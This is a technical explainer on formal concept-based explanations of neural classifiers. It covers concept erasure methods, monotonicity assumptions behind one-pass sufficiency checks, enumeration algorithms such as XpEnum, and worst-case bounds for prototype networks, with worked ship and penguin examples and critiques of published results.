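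The best reply is a control experiment by Belrose and colleagues. They erased information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several language models. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, but it stayed at 0.69 when they instead removed the same number of random directions. So the increase was not simply the result of editing the model's representations. Random removal did some harm in the smallest model they tried, where the error rose from 0.90 to 0.99.

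The result of the same experiment depends heavily on the erasure method. An older method, SAL, also removes every linear trace of the concept but ignores correlations between the coordinates. It raised LLaMA's error to 3.24, which is worse than predicting each token from its frequency alone. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL damages other useful information, and that anyone who relied on it would have overestimated the importance of parts of speech.

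The control is less reassuring for sufficient sets than for contrastive ones. The part-of-speech experiment removed fewer than 20 directions per layer. Erasing a contrastive set of one or two concepts is an even smaller edit, but testing whether {harbour} is sufficient means erasing nearly the whole vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts. Centring helps a little, because a strength of zero then corresponds to an average picture, though a picture that is average in every concept except harbour is still unlike anything in the training data. A matching control would erase the same number of random directions.

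### Concepts that occur together

Concepts that usually appear together are hard to separate by any method. Orthogonal erasure can remove "water" and keep "boat" at full strength, but the result may represent a combination the head was rarely or never trained on. Plain projection does not restore the part of "boat" that is lost with "water", so "boat" becomes weaker. The geometry alone does not determine which method is the right test.

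LEACE has a related limit. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study it for medical images, where a hospital might want to share embeddings for one diagnosis without revealing other facts about the patients. Their theorem applies equally to ships and the sea. Suppose that, after erasure, no linear classifier can detect "sea" among the ship pictures, or among the pictures without ships. Let m₁ be the average embedding of the ship pictures and m₀ that of the rest. Then

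average with sea − average without sea = (p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)

where p₁ is the share of ships among pictures with sea, and p₀ their share among pictures without it. Erasing "sea" from the whole collection requires the left side to be zero. If ships are more common at sea, p₁ − p₀ is not zero, so m₁ must equal m₀, and no linear classifier can tell ships from other pictures any more. An eraser that removes "sea" from the collection as a whole and keeps a linear signal for "ship" must therefore leave "sea" detectable within at least one of the two groups.

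He and colleagues found such traces after LEACE in all four vision encoders they tested, using 85 pairs of face attributes. The more strongly two attributes were associated, the more the test results on the whole collection differed from those within the groups. This matters for explaining behaviours, because a behaviour consists of pictures of a single class. The concept "sea" may have been erased on average over the whole dataset and still distinguish one ship picture from another.

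Erasers can protect a chosen concept, but to the detriment of others. SPLICE (unrelated to SpLiCE), by Holstege and colleagues, adds a condition to LEACE that the covariance between the embeddings and a second label must stay exactly the same. Among all erasers that meet both conditions, SPLICE changes the embeddings least. It could, for example, erase "bay" and protect "sea". It requires labels for both concepts, and it has no solution if they correspond to the same direction after whitening.

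He and colleagues suggest a different compromise, a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each group but preserves the difference between groups. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE. For explanations, it would suit testing whether the sea matters among ships, but it would leave in place whatever the sea contributes to separating ships from other classes.

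### Traces that a linear test misses

All three methods treat a concept as a direction, but an embedding can encode a concept without such a direction. In the earlier example of tigers, zebras, lions and cows, the striped and unstriped animals have the same average embedding, so LEACE would leave the embeddings unchanged and a classifier with a curved boundary could still detect the stripes.

The head's choice of class can still depend on an erased concept, even though the head is linear and a linear classifier cannot read the concept. LEACE guarantees that each class's score has the same average with and without the concept, but the head then picks the class with the highest score, and that step is not linear. For example, when a linear head names one of the four animals correctly, we can tell from its answer whether the animal has stripes.

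Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. Other researchers have tried erasers with curved boundaries, but an eraser fitted to one family of curves did not work well against another.

### Erasing learned features

Sparse autoencoder features may overlap less than neurons do. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) tested this on two language models in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. In one comparison, they took the 80 most active neurons and the 80 most active autoencoder features for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of these neurons were common to all four, compared with about 18% of these features. Larger autoencoders had less overlap.

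They then suppressed one concept at a time and measured how much more this damaged the target concept than the others. Their own method weakens each unit in proportion to the probability that its current value came from the target concept. It worked better on autoencoder features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, and another method of partial suppression did so in all 40. Setting the chosen units to zero worked better on the features in only 19 of 40, so the features had no advantage there. This could be a problem for concept explanations, which only turn concepts fully on or off. The definitions might have to allow a concept to be partly suppressed for the explanations to benefit from these features.

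The evidence from image classifiers is more encouraging. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of a ResNet-18 and found that most classes had one dominant feature. It suppressed a feature by shrinking the final layer's weights on the coordinates that the feature contributes to. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. Results for a vision transformer were similar. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the effects on other classes were larger.

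Features that several classes share are more informative than a feature that stands for one class, which explains little because it only restates the answer. Flovik found a shared feature for towers, which responds to churches and to old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected its recognition of churches, probably because steeples and stained glass are enough to identify a church. Suppressing it also slightly improved accuracy on chainsaws, which are unrelated to towers. Flovik takes this as a sign that the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against chainsaws.

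## Searching for minimal sets of concepts

Once every concept has a vector and an erasure method, we can explain a classification by searching through sets of concepts. Canizales and colleagues use a binary list b to mark which concepts in the embedding z keep their strength (1) and which are erased (0), and write erase(z, b) for the resulting embedding. A set of concepts is sufficient for the class c if the network classifies erase(z, b) as c for every b that keeps all the concepts in the set. It is contrastive if the network gives another class for some b that erases only concepts in the set.

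### From 2ⁿ settings to one

The full check of a sufficient set tests every combination of keeping or erasing the free concepts, which are those outside the set. If the vocabulary has 300 concepts and the set has ten, there are 2²⁹⁰ combinations, or about 10⁸⁷. The one-pass check tests only the combination in which all the free concepts are erased, so it needs one erasure and one run of the head.

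Canizales and colleagues prove that the two checks agree if the head is monotone, which means that for every image, every setting b and every concept j,

head(erase(z, b)) = c → head(erase(z, b[j ↦ 1])) = c

where b[j ↦ 1] is the same list with switch j at 1. Restoring a concept may turn another class into c, but never c into another class.

This is enough because if S passes the one-pass check, it also passes the full check. Any other setting in the full check keeps some of the free concepts, so we can reach it from the one-pass setting by restoring those concepts one at a time. The class starts at c, and each step leaves it at c. Conversely, if S passes the full check, it passes the one-pass check, because the one-pass setting is one of the settings in the full check.

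The same argument applies in reverse to a contrastive set Y. Suppose erasing some of the concepts in Y changes the class. Erasing the rest cannot change the class back to c, because restoring them would then turn c into another class. So the only test needed is to erase all of Y at once.

### A road in the photograph

The two checks disagree on the earlier ship head that also subtracts 3 points for a road. It outputs "ship" when

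4·harbour + 2·boat + 2·water − 3·road > 3.5

and the photograph, which contains all four concepts, has a total of 5.

| Concepts kept | Total in the one-pass check | Lowest total in the full check | Truly sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {harbour} | 4 | 1 | no |
| {boat, water} | 4 | 1 | no |
| {harbour, boat} | 6 | 3 | no |
| {harbour, water} | 6 | 3 | no |
| {harbour, road} | 1 | 1 | no |
| {harbour, boat, water} | 8 | 5 | yes |

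This head is not monotone, since restoring the road can change the prediction from "ship" to another class. The one-pass check accepts {harbour} and {boat, water} because it always erases the road too, but the only minimal sufficient explanation is {harbour, boat, water}.

One extra run of the head catches this mistake. Erasing "boat" alone reduces the total from 5 to 3, so {boat} is contrastive. The duality proof showed that every sufficient set must share a member with every contrastive set, so {harbour} is not sufficient. With the vocabularies used here, erasing each concept individually takes at most 300 runs per photograph, and any concept whose erasure changes the class must belong to every sufficient set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) recommends using the duality to find a smallest sufficient set, because finding the contrastive sets and then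 their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly.

The correct explanation does not include the road, although the road is the reason it needs three concepts. Erasing the road only raises the total, so it does not help change the class, and the road appears in no minimal contrastive explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that a feature occurs in some minimal sufficient explanation exactly when it occurs in some minimal contrastive one, so the road appears in no minimal sufficient explanation either.

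### Contrastive explanations need no monotone head

The two checks can also give different results for contrastive sets. The set {harbour, road} is contrastive by the full definition, because one permitted setting erases the harbour and leaves the road, which gives a total of 1. The one-pass check erases both, which gives a total of 4, so it rejects the set. But {harbour, road} is not minimal, because {harbour} is contrastive by itself. Both checks accept {harbour}.

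Canizales and colleagues prove that the two checks give the same minimal contrastive explanations for any head. Suppose that Y is minimal under the full definition, and take a setting that changes the class while keeping everything outside Y. Let Y* be the set of concepts that this setting erases. Y* is a contrastive subset of Y, and Y is minimal, so Y* must equal Y. The setting therefore erases all of Y, which is what the one-pass check does. No smaller set passes the one-pass check, because that set would then be contrastive under the full definition. The converse uses the same step.

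There is no such theorem for sufficient sets, because a set is sufficient only if it guarantees the classification for every setting of the other concepts, and a single run of the head can disprove this but not prove it.

### How often restoring a concept breaks an explanation

Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption on the classifiers they wanted to explain. They used zero-shot CLIP on two datasets, RIVAL10 and EuroSAT. For each dataset, they also retrained only the final layer of one copy of ResNet18 and one of VGG19. RIVAL10 has 2,000 images per class. EuroSAT has 2,700 satellite images of each of ten kinds of land, such as annual crops, pasture and rivers.

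For each of ten behaviours, they took the 50 explanations of each kind that applied to the most images, and five random images for each. They used orthogonal erasure. To test a sufficient set, they restored ten random concepts one after another and repeated the one-pass check after each. To test a contrastive set, they erased ten more concepts in the same way. Each figure in the table is based on 2,500 checks. A monotone head would score 100% throughout.

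| Network | Images | Sufficient sets: checks passed | Contrastive sets: checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Deer, correct | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| ResNet18 | Cars, correct | 72.2% | 87.2% |
| ResNet18 | Annual crops, correct | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| VGG19 | Cats, correct | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| VGG19 | Annual crops, correct | 98.9% | 78.6% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | Equines classified as cars | too few images | 92.3% |
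| ResNet18 | Trucks classified as something else | 65.5% | 93.9% |
| ResNet18 | Rivers classified as annual crops | 52.5% | 90.0% |
| VGG19 | Deer classified as cars | too few images | 83.4% |
| VGG19 | Lakes classified as pasture | 99.1% | 79.6% |

Canizales and colleagues accept that the heads are not strictly monotone. They interpret the figures for sufficient sets as probabilities and conclude that the class stays the same in the great majority of nearby settings. For the rivers, though, it stays the same in barely more than half.

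A failed check also proves that the set of concepts is not sufficient for that image, because the class changed even though the supposedly sufficient concepts kept their strength. For the rivers, 47.5% of the checks failed, so at least 47.5% of the tested pairs of explanation and image had at least one failure. The true share is probably higher, because the failures are unlikely to all fall in so few pairs.

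The test also examines only one end of the range, because restoring ten concepts out of 200 or 300 leaves nearly everything erased. Canizales and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that settings near the original embedding are easy cases in which the class hardly ever changes. Their own lists of the most common explanations include a counterexample. For the lakes that VGG19 classified as pasture, {fog, smoke, comet, duck} is listed as sufficient in 96% of the images, and {sea} as contrastive in all of them. So in about 96% of these images, the four concepts are listed as sufficient but are not, because erasing only "sea" leaves them in place and still changes the class. Yet this behaviour had the best score in the test, 99.1%.

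The explanations for ResNet18's annual crop images show the same conflict, with {plate} listed as sufficient in 99% of the images and {brown} as contrastive in all of them. For the deer images that zero-shot CLIP classified correctly, the most common explanations are consistent, because the most common contrastive set, {wildlife, hunting, rack, forest}, shares a concept with each of the three most common sufficient sets, {hunting}, {wildlife} and {rack, forest}.

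### A full check that avoids the exponential

The researchers assume a monotone head to avoid testing 2ⁿ settings, but two of their three erasure methods allow a different shortcut. With orthogonal erasure, erasing several concepts changes the embedding by the sum of the changes from erasing each one alone. The same is true of SpLiCE once it has split the embedding into weighted concepts. The ResNet18 and VGG19 heads are linear, and CLIP, which compares the embedding with a vector for each class, ranks the classes as a linear head would.

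Each concept j therefore has a fixed effect dⱼₖ on the lead of class c over a rival class k, namely the amount by which the lead shrinks when j is erased. A negative dⱼₖ means that the concept favours the rival. If Lₖ is the lead with every concept kept, S is sufficient exactly when, for every rival k,

Lₖ − Σ_{j ∉ S} max(0, dⱼₖ) > 0

The sum describes the worst case, in which every free concept that supports c against k is erased and every free concept that favours k is kept. For the ship, the lead is 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. With only the harbour fixed, erasing the boat and the water lowers the lead by 2 each, to −2.5, so {harbour} fails. With the harbour, boat and water fixed, only the road is free, and erasing it can only raise the lead, so the lead is never below 1.5.

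The formula needs only one run with everything kept and one run per concept, so 301 runs would be enough to determine whether any set from a vocabulary of 300 words is sufficient. It requires that nothing rescales the embedding after erasure, and it does not apply to LEACE, because the effects of erasing different concepts with LEACE do not simply add up.

The formula also explains why real heads fail the monotonicity test. A linear head is certain to be monotone only if no concept in the photograph supports a rival class. The vocabularies contain the words with the greatest average strength, whichever class they support, so a photograph of a truck is likely to contain a concept that supports "car".

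### Depth-bounded enumeration

Canizales and colleagues use three search algorithms, all of which rely on the one-pass check. The simplest, NaiveEnum, builds sets from the bottom up. It runs once for sufficient sets and once for contrastive sets:

1. Test the empty set, and stop if it passes.
2. Extend each set that failed in the previous round by one concept, in every possible way.
3. Record the extended sets that pass, and keep the ones that fail for the next round.
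4. Repeat until the sets have K members.

The researchers limit the search to sets of at most K = 2 concepts. Without this limit, it would eventually cover every set. With 300 concepts, there are 44,850 pairs to test, and triples would add about 4.5 million sets. They justify excluding longer explanations by observing that short ones apply to the most images.

The search for contrastive sets returns the correct result for the photograph with the road. It finds {harbour}, {boat} and {water} in the first round, and no pair that contains the road passes. The search for sufficient sets records {harbour} and then {boat, water}, which are both wrong, and never reaches the correct set, which has three concepts.

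The algorithm also records {harbour, boat} and {harbour, water}, although it is meant to skip any set that contains a known explanation, in this case {harbour}. As printed, it only avoids extending {harbour}, so it can still reach {harbour, boat} by extending {boat}, which is not an explanation by itself. Comparing each new set with the explanations already found would remove both sets.

### Hitting-set enumeration

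XpEnum, which Canizales and colleagues adapted from the work of Ignatiev and colleagues, finds both kinds of explanation together. It keeps a list of each. In every round:

1. A solver proposes a candidate S, a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far that does not contain any sufficient explanation found so far. If there is none, the search ends.
2. The one-pass check erases everything outside S.
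3. If the class stays the same, the algorithm shrinks S by deletion and adds the result to the sufficient list.
4. If the class changes, the erased concepts form a contrastive set. The algorithm shrinks this set instead and adds the result to the contrastive list.

The table shows the search on the original ship photograph, without the road. When shrinking the set of concepts, the algorithm tries removing the harbour first, then the boat, then the water.

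| Round | Candidate | Total with only the candidate kept | Explanation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty set | 0 | Contrastive: {harbour, water} |
| 2 | {harbour} | 4 | Sufficient: {harbour} |
| 3 | {water} | 2 | Contrastive: {harbour, boat} |
| 4 | {boat, water} | 4 | Sufficient: {boat, water} |
| 5 | None left | – | Search ends |

In round 1 there is nothing to hit, so the candidate is the empty set. Erasing all three concepts changes the class. The algorithm cannot drop the harbour from the erased set, because erasing only the boat and the water leaves 4 points. It can drop the boat but must then keep the water. In round 3 the candidate must hit {harbour, water} without containing the harbour, which leaves only the water. In round 5, a hitting set without the harbour would need both the boat and the water, but that pair is already on the list. The search then ends, which proves that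 the four minimal explanations it has found are the only ones.

Each round produces an explanation that is not yet on either list, and takes at most n + 1 runs of the head for n concepts. The number of rounds can still be very large, because there can be far more explanations of one kind than of the other. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) reports the same limit for simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols, although finding a single explanation there is quite efficient.

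### Deletion can stop too early

If the road is added to the photograph and comes last in the shrinking order, XpEnum goes through the same five rounds and returns the same four sets, all of which are now wrong. The only minimal sufficient explanation is {harbour, boat, water}, and the minimal contrastive ones are {harbour}, {boat} and {water}.

The error begins in round 1. Erasing all four concepts leaves 0 points. The algorithm tries to drop the harbour from the erased set, but erasing only the boat, the water and the road leaves 4 points, so the harbour stays in. It drops the boat and then tries to drop the water, but erasing only the harbour and the road leaves 4 points, so the water stays in. It then drops the road. The result is {harbour, water}, although erasing either of these alone would change the class. The algorithm tested both while the road was also erased, and it did not test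 them again after dropping the road.

Comparing the two lists would not reveal the problem, because each wrong sufficient set shares a member with each wrong contrastive set. The single erasures have to be found another way, such as by the depth-bounded search.

Canizales and colleagues state that a non-monotone head does not affect the correctness of their algorithms for contrastive explanations. Their theorem does not establish this. Under the theorem, a set is minimal if it passes the one-pass check and every smaller set fails, but the shrinking step tests only some of them. The set {harbour, water} is contrastive, since erasing both changes the class, but it is not minimal.

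The same thing can happen when the algorithm shrinks a sufficient set. If it starts from all four concepts and tries removing them in the same order, it drops only the road, which comes last. It returns {harbour, boat, water}, although {harbour} alone passes the one-pass check. The returned set is the truly sufficient one, but only because of the order. If the algorithm tries removing the road first, it ends with {boat, water}.

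Repeating the pass until no concept can be dropped gives a locally minimal set. The deletion search in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) also guarantees only local minimality. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) proves that, for linear models with independent features, every locally minimal probabilistic explanation is also subset-minimal. The same holds for the ship head under the one-pass check, because if no single concept can be dropped from a passing set, each one must add points, and dropping several would lower the total even further.

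With three classes, a linear head can also make repeated deletion fail. Suppose "ship" always has 1 point. The concept "wheels" adds 2 points to "car" and takes 2 from "plane", and "wings" does the opposite. "Ship" wins by 1 to 0 if both concepts or neither are kept, but if only one is kept, "car" or "plane" wins with 2 points. Deletion therefore can't drop either concept from {wheels, wings}, even though the empty set also gives "ship".

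*Unifying Formal Explanations* finds that, in its setting, greedy deletion reaches a subset-minimal explanation when the quantity it measures is monotone. That quantity is monotone for explanations of a whole domain but not for explanations of single inputs, and the lack of monotonicity is why greedy deletion fails for single inputs.

The published lists contain sets that are not minimal. For the misclassified lakes, {fog, smoke, comet, duck} appears in 96% of the images and {fog, smoke} in 56%, so at least 52% of the images have both sets. The depth-bounded search stops at two concepts, so the set of four must come from a search that deletes concepts from a larger set.

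### What "formal" means here

Canizales and colleagues describe formal explanations as ones that guarantee sufficiency or necessity, as well as minimality. Their contrastive sets partly meet this standard. Each one comes with an erasure that changed the class, which proves that the set is contrastive but not that it is minimal. A sufficient set comes with one erasure that did not change the class. This shows only that the class stays the same when the rest of the vocabulary is erased, which is the fixed-baseline version of sufficiency. This is useful to know, but it is a guarantee about other settings only if the head is monotone.

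Passing the full check would still not guarantee sufficiency over all inputs. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) uses "deletion sufficiency" for explanations tested only on what remains of one input after deletions. It shows that this property is strictly weaker than sufficiency and guarantees nothing about any other input. The property can also be trivial. A planar graph is a network of points and lines that can be drawn without lines crossing. It stays planar whatever we delete, so a single point counts as an explanation of "planar". Similarly, if an image classifier outputs "deer" for an embedding with nothing recognisable left in it, the empty set may count as an explanation of many "deer" classifications.

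### Cross-image saturation

XpSatEnum starts from the explanations that another search, here XpEnum, has found for each image in a behaviour. It looks for explanations that several images share:

1. Collect every distinct explanation found for any image in the group.
2. For each image, take each collected explanation that is not yet on that image's list.
3. Run the one-pass check on this image. If the set passes, shrink it by deletion and add the result to the list.

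Suppose XpEnum reached its limit on one ship photograph after finding {boat, water}, but found {harbour} on another. Saturation tries {harbour} on the first photograph too. Without this step, a count of how many images share an explanation would depend partly on where each search stopped. Saturation cannot find a set that no image's search led to, and it repeats any error of the one-pass check across the whole group.

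### Counts and running times

The researchers stopped XpEnum after 250 rounds per image and ended any run that reached ten hours. The table gives the average number of explanations per image with orthogonal erasure, listing sufficient sets first and contrastive sets second.

| Behaviour | Hitting-set search | Depth-bounded search | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars, correct | 42.5 / 8.0 | 216.2 / 3.5 | 547.7 / 1,601.7 |
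| ResNet18, trucks, misclassified | 28.6 / 7.1 | 614.4 / 400.9 | 87.7 / 45.8 |
| VGG19, cats, correct | 62.6 / 7.1 | 167.0 / 48.1 | 713.6 / 336.8 |
| VGG19, lakes classified as pasture | 194.9 / 51.6 | 3.8 / 464.7 | 10,233.8 / 665.0 |

Each round of the hitting-set search adds one explanation, so 250 rounds should give 250 explanations unless the search ends early. The search found 246.5 for the lakes but only 50.5 for the cars. If the search for the cars had ended because no candidates were left, and the head were monotone, its lists would be complete and saturation could not have raised the number of contrastive sets from 8 to about 1,602. Either something else stopped the search, or it ended too soon because the head is not monotone, as happens for the ship with the road.

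The next table gives running times for a behaviour of 700 images.

| Search | Orthogonal erasure | SpLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting-set | 5 to 10 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes | often over 10 hours |
| Depth-bounded | 1.5 to 2 hours | 1.5 to 2 hours | nearly 2 hours for 150 concepts, about 10 for 500 |
| Saturation | 5 hours on average | 2 hours on average | slowest of all; can exceed 40 GB of GPU memory |

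At its fastest, the search takes less than a second per image, whereas the verified pixel explanations of De Palma and colleagues took 21 seconds on a network with 20 hidden units. The search is faster largely because it uses a single run of the head where the verified method needs a proof.

The erasure methods differ in how much work they can reuse. Orthogonal erasure uses matrices that can be calculated in advance, and SpLiCE splits each embedding into concepts only once. LEACE needs a new transformation for every combination of concepts, but can reuse it on other images. This helps the depth-bounded search, which tests the same sets on every image, more than the hitting-set search, which takes a different path for each image and rarely repeats a combination.

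This is why LEACE produced almost no sufficient explanations. The hitting-set search starts with small candidates, which usually fail and yield contrastive sets, and reaches sufficient sets only later. With LEACE, it typically found about ten contrastive sets per image before time ran out. The depth-bounded search finished, but no set of one or two concepts preserved the class. LEACE does not protect the concepts being kept, so erasing about 150 to 300 others probably removes much of them too. Saturation then had no sufficient sets to transfer between images.

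Canizales and colleagues list only two LEACE sufficient sets, {solar, display} and {solar, court}, both for satellite images of permanent crops that CLIP classified as highways. Each set applies to about 2% of the images, but the paper's table of counts shows no LEACE sufficient sets for that behaviour.

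## Proving sufficiency from bounds on internal activations

The one-pass check erases every concept outside a set, so it tests only one of the many states those concepts could be in. A stricter approach gives each free quantity inside the network a range of allowed values and proves that no combination of values in those ranges changes the class. Verifiers do this for pixels, but they must track the ranges through every layer. When the free quantities feed directly into a last layer that only computes weighted sums, the worst case can be calculated with arithmetic, without a solver.

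### What a list of similarities guarantees

Soria and colleagues apply this idea to ProtoPNet, the kind of network in the earlier penguin example. Its encoder produces a grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image, instead of a single embedding. The network compares every patch with every prototype and keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype as that prototype's activation.

ProtoPNet's own explanation lists the k prototypes with the highest activations. For k = 1, the explanation of penguin picture A is that the royal beak prototype has activation 8. This is also true of picture B, yet the network classifies B as "emperor".

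The list also implies that no other activation exceeds 8. To test whether this guarantees "royal", we give each free prototype the value that most favours "emperor". The emperor beak, the neck patch and the black back rise to 8, the crests fall to 0, and "emperor" outscores "royal" by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch to the list lowers the maximum for the other three prototypes to 3, which is why the two prototypes together were sufficient.

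The same test works for any number of classes. For each rival class, the test sets each free prototype to its highest allowed activation if its weight is larger for the rival than for the predicted class, and to its lowest otherwise. If the predicted class still scores higher than the rival in every case, the list is sufficient. Soria and colleagues call the result an abductive latent explanation, where "latent" refers to the network's internal vectors.

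### How one distance limits the others

ProtoPNet computes the similarity between a patch's vector and a prototype as log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance between them and ε is a small constant, so similarity falls as d grows. The prototypes are fixed after training, so a patch's distance to one prototype also bounds its distance to the others.

The triangle inequality gives the simplest limits. For a patch z and prototypes p and q,

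|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

If a patch is at distance 1 from the royal beak, which is at distance 5 from the neck patch prototype, then the patch's distance from the neck patch prototype is between 4 and 6. Its similarity to that prototype is therefore at most 0.06, compared with 0.69 for the royal beak.

The second method uses two known distances together. A patch at distance r₁ from one prototype and r₂ from another lies where two spheres centred on the prototypes meet. If the prototypes are a distance d apart, the smallest ball containing that intersection has a radius equal to the height of a triangle with sides r₁, r₂ and d, measured from side d. For example, if the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (5, 0) and the patch is 3 from the first and 4 from the second, the ball has its centre at (1.8, 0) and a radius of 2.4. The table shows what each method proves about the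 patch's distance to a third prototype.

| Third prototype | Triangle inequality | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| At (1.8, 10) | 7.2 to 13.2 | 7.6 to 12.4 |
| At (10, 0) | 7 to 9 | 5.8 to 10.6 |

Neither method is always better. Soria and colleagues prove that the ball never grows when the search adds another distance, but a smaller ball with a different centre can give a worse limit for a particular prototype.

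The printed formula for the ball's centre also needs correcting. It always places the centre on the side of the first prototype that faces the second. When r₂² is greater than d² + r₁², the spheres meet on the opposite side, so the ball misses the patch and the limits are invalid.

### Three ways to build the explanation

The top-k method adds prototypes from highest activation to lowest until the list passes the test. The result is the smallest possible list in this format, because a list that skipped a high activation would wrongly imply that this activation was low.

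The triangle and ball methods build explanations from pairs of a patch and a prototype, together with the distance between the two. The search adds the closest pairs first until the bounds guarantee the class. It then tries removing each pair once and keeps only those necessary for the guarantee. The result is minimal only relative to the bounds, because a smaller set might be sufficient even if the bounds are too loose to prove it.

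Removing pairs in a single pass also works only if a necessary pair remains necessary after other pairs are removed. Soria and colleagues state that this holds for all their methods. It holds for the triangle inequality, where an extra distance can only tighten the limits, but not for the ball method. In the example, the distance to the prototype at (5, 0) alone proves that the patch is at most 9 from the prototype at (10, 0). Adding the distance to the prototype at (0, 0) raises this limit to 10.6. A single pass with the ball method may therefore leave pairs that the proof does not need.

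The table gives average explanation sizes. CUB200 contains photographs of 200 bird species. A dash means there is no reported result, because some of these runs exceeded a two-day limit.

| Dataset | Patches | Top-k: prototypes | Triangle: pairs | Ball: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 675 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 41.4 | 8.7 | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 896.6 | 323.2 | 672.9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 16 | 287.7 | 546.9 | – |
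| Oxford Pet | 49 | 77.7 | 3,755 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 49 | 24.9 | 5,072 | – |
| CUB200 | 49 | 239.3 | 10,653 | – |

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class by default, and Soria and colleagues conclude that a list of the top ten is usually misleading. The averages support a weaker claim, because an average above ten does not show how many images need more than ten prototypes. Also, when a list fails the test, the counterexample is only a set of activations that the bounds allow, and there may be no image that produces them.

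Images that the network misclassifies need far longer explanations. On CUB200, the triangle method used an average of 671 patch-prototype pairs for correct predictions and 98,000 for incorrect ones, which is every possible pair of the 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes. Soria and colleagues suggest using explanation size as a warning of uncertainty. This seems plausible, because when a class wins narrowly, even small changes in the activations could change the prediction.

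### Other kinds of prototype network

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to networks that measure similarity differently. Only the bounds have to change, since the last layer is still a weighted sum.

- **TesNet** uses the cosine of the angle between a patch and a prototype. The usual "cosine distance", 1 minus the cosine, violates the triangle inequality, but the angle itself obeys it. If a patch is 20° from one prototype, and that prototype is 70° from another, the patch is between 50° and 90° from the other, so their similarity is between 0 and 0.64. The balls become circular caps on a sphere.
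- **PIP-Net** makes the similarities at each patch add up to 1. Fixing one of them at 0.7 therefore leaves at most 0.3 for any other. Its last layer also has no negative weights and many zeros, so the search can start by fixing every prototype that contributes to the predicted class. This settles that class's score exactly, and the search then fixes prototypes that could help the strongest rival.
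- **Gaussian networks** give each prototype its own spread. Multiplying by the spread turns their distances into ordinary ones, so the original limits apply.
- **ProtoPool** subtracts a prototype's average similarity over all patches from its highest. The upper limit is the highest possible maximum minus the lowest possible average.

The next table gives the top-k results for CUB200.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in the explanation | Time per image |
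|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 1.0 s |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 0.2 s |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 1.0 s |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 2.1 s |
| Gaussian | 81.4% | 95 | 0.3 s |

Explanation lengths vary widely around the averages. For PIP-Net the standard deviation is 38, about twice the average, so a few images probably have very long explanations while most have short ones.

The methods based on pairs are much slower. For ProtoPNet on CUB200, the triangle method took 214 seconds per image and the ball method took about 41 minutes. Both methods exceeded the time limit for TesNet and the Gaussian network. On Oxford Pet, the ball method used 733 pairs and took three seconds, while the triangle method used 7,869 pairs and took 106 seconds.

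According to Soria and colleagues, explanations of this kind need at least one pair for every patch. An activation is the maximum over all patches, so a patch with no known distance could match any prototype perfectly. A 7×7 grid therefore needs at least 49 pairs. The earlier MNIST result does not fit this rule, since 6.2 pairs cannot cover 16 patches.

Soria and colleagues recommend PIP-Net's design and state that it has the smallest explanations on every dataset. But on Oxford Pet, TesNet's explanations contained 4.4% of its prototypes, or about 16 if it has ten for each of the 37 breeds, while PIP-Net's best average was 30. They also prefer to compare networks by the share of all possible pairs that an explanation contains. PIP-Net's share on Oxford Pet is only 0.1%, mainly because the network has so many possible pairs, but the reader still has to look at 190 pairs.

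### The worst-case margin of a linear layer

OPTIMUS-Prime, the method of Hoarau and colleagues, needs no prototypes. It works on the neurons just before a linear last layer and requires each activation to lie between 0 and 1. Let c be the predicted class and k a rival. For activations x, the lead of c over k is

fc(x) − fk(x) = δₖ + Σ_q x_q·Δ_qk

where Δ_qk is neuron q's weight for c minus its weight for k, and δₖ is the difference between the two classes' constant terms.

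Suppose that we fix the neurons in a set S at their values v_q in this image and let the others vary. Each free neuron contributes x_q·Δ_qk to the lead. If Δ_qk is positive, the worst value of x_q is 0 and the contribution is 0. If Δ_qk is negative, the worst value is 1 and the contribution is Δ_qk. The free neurons can all take their worst values at once, so the smallest possible lead is

Γₖ(S) = δₖ + Σ_{q ∈ S} v_q·Δ_qk + Σ_{q ∉ S} min(0, Δ_qk)

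This is the worst-case margin. S is sufficient exactly when Γₖ(S) is positive for every rival k. If the margin is zero or negative for some rival, the values that produce it are a counterexample, so this test, unlike the one using distance limits, never rejects a set that is sufficient over these ranges.

In the ship example with the road, we can treat the four concepts as neurons with activation 1. Fixing the harbour, the boat and the water gives a margin of 4 + 2 + 2 − 3 − 3.5 = 1.5, where the 3 is for the road and the 3.5 is the threshold. Dropping any one of the three makes the margin negative. The full check over erasures gave the same answer, because the road was already at full strength in the photograph.

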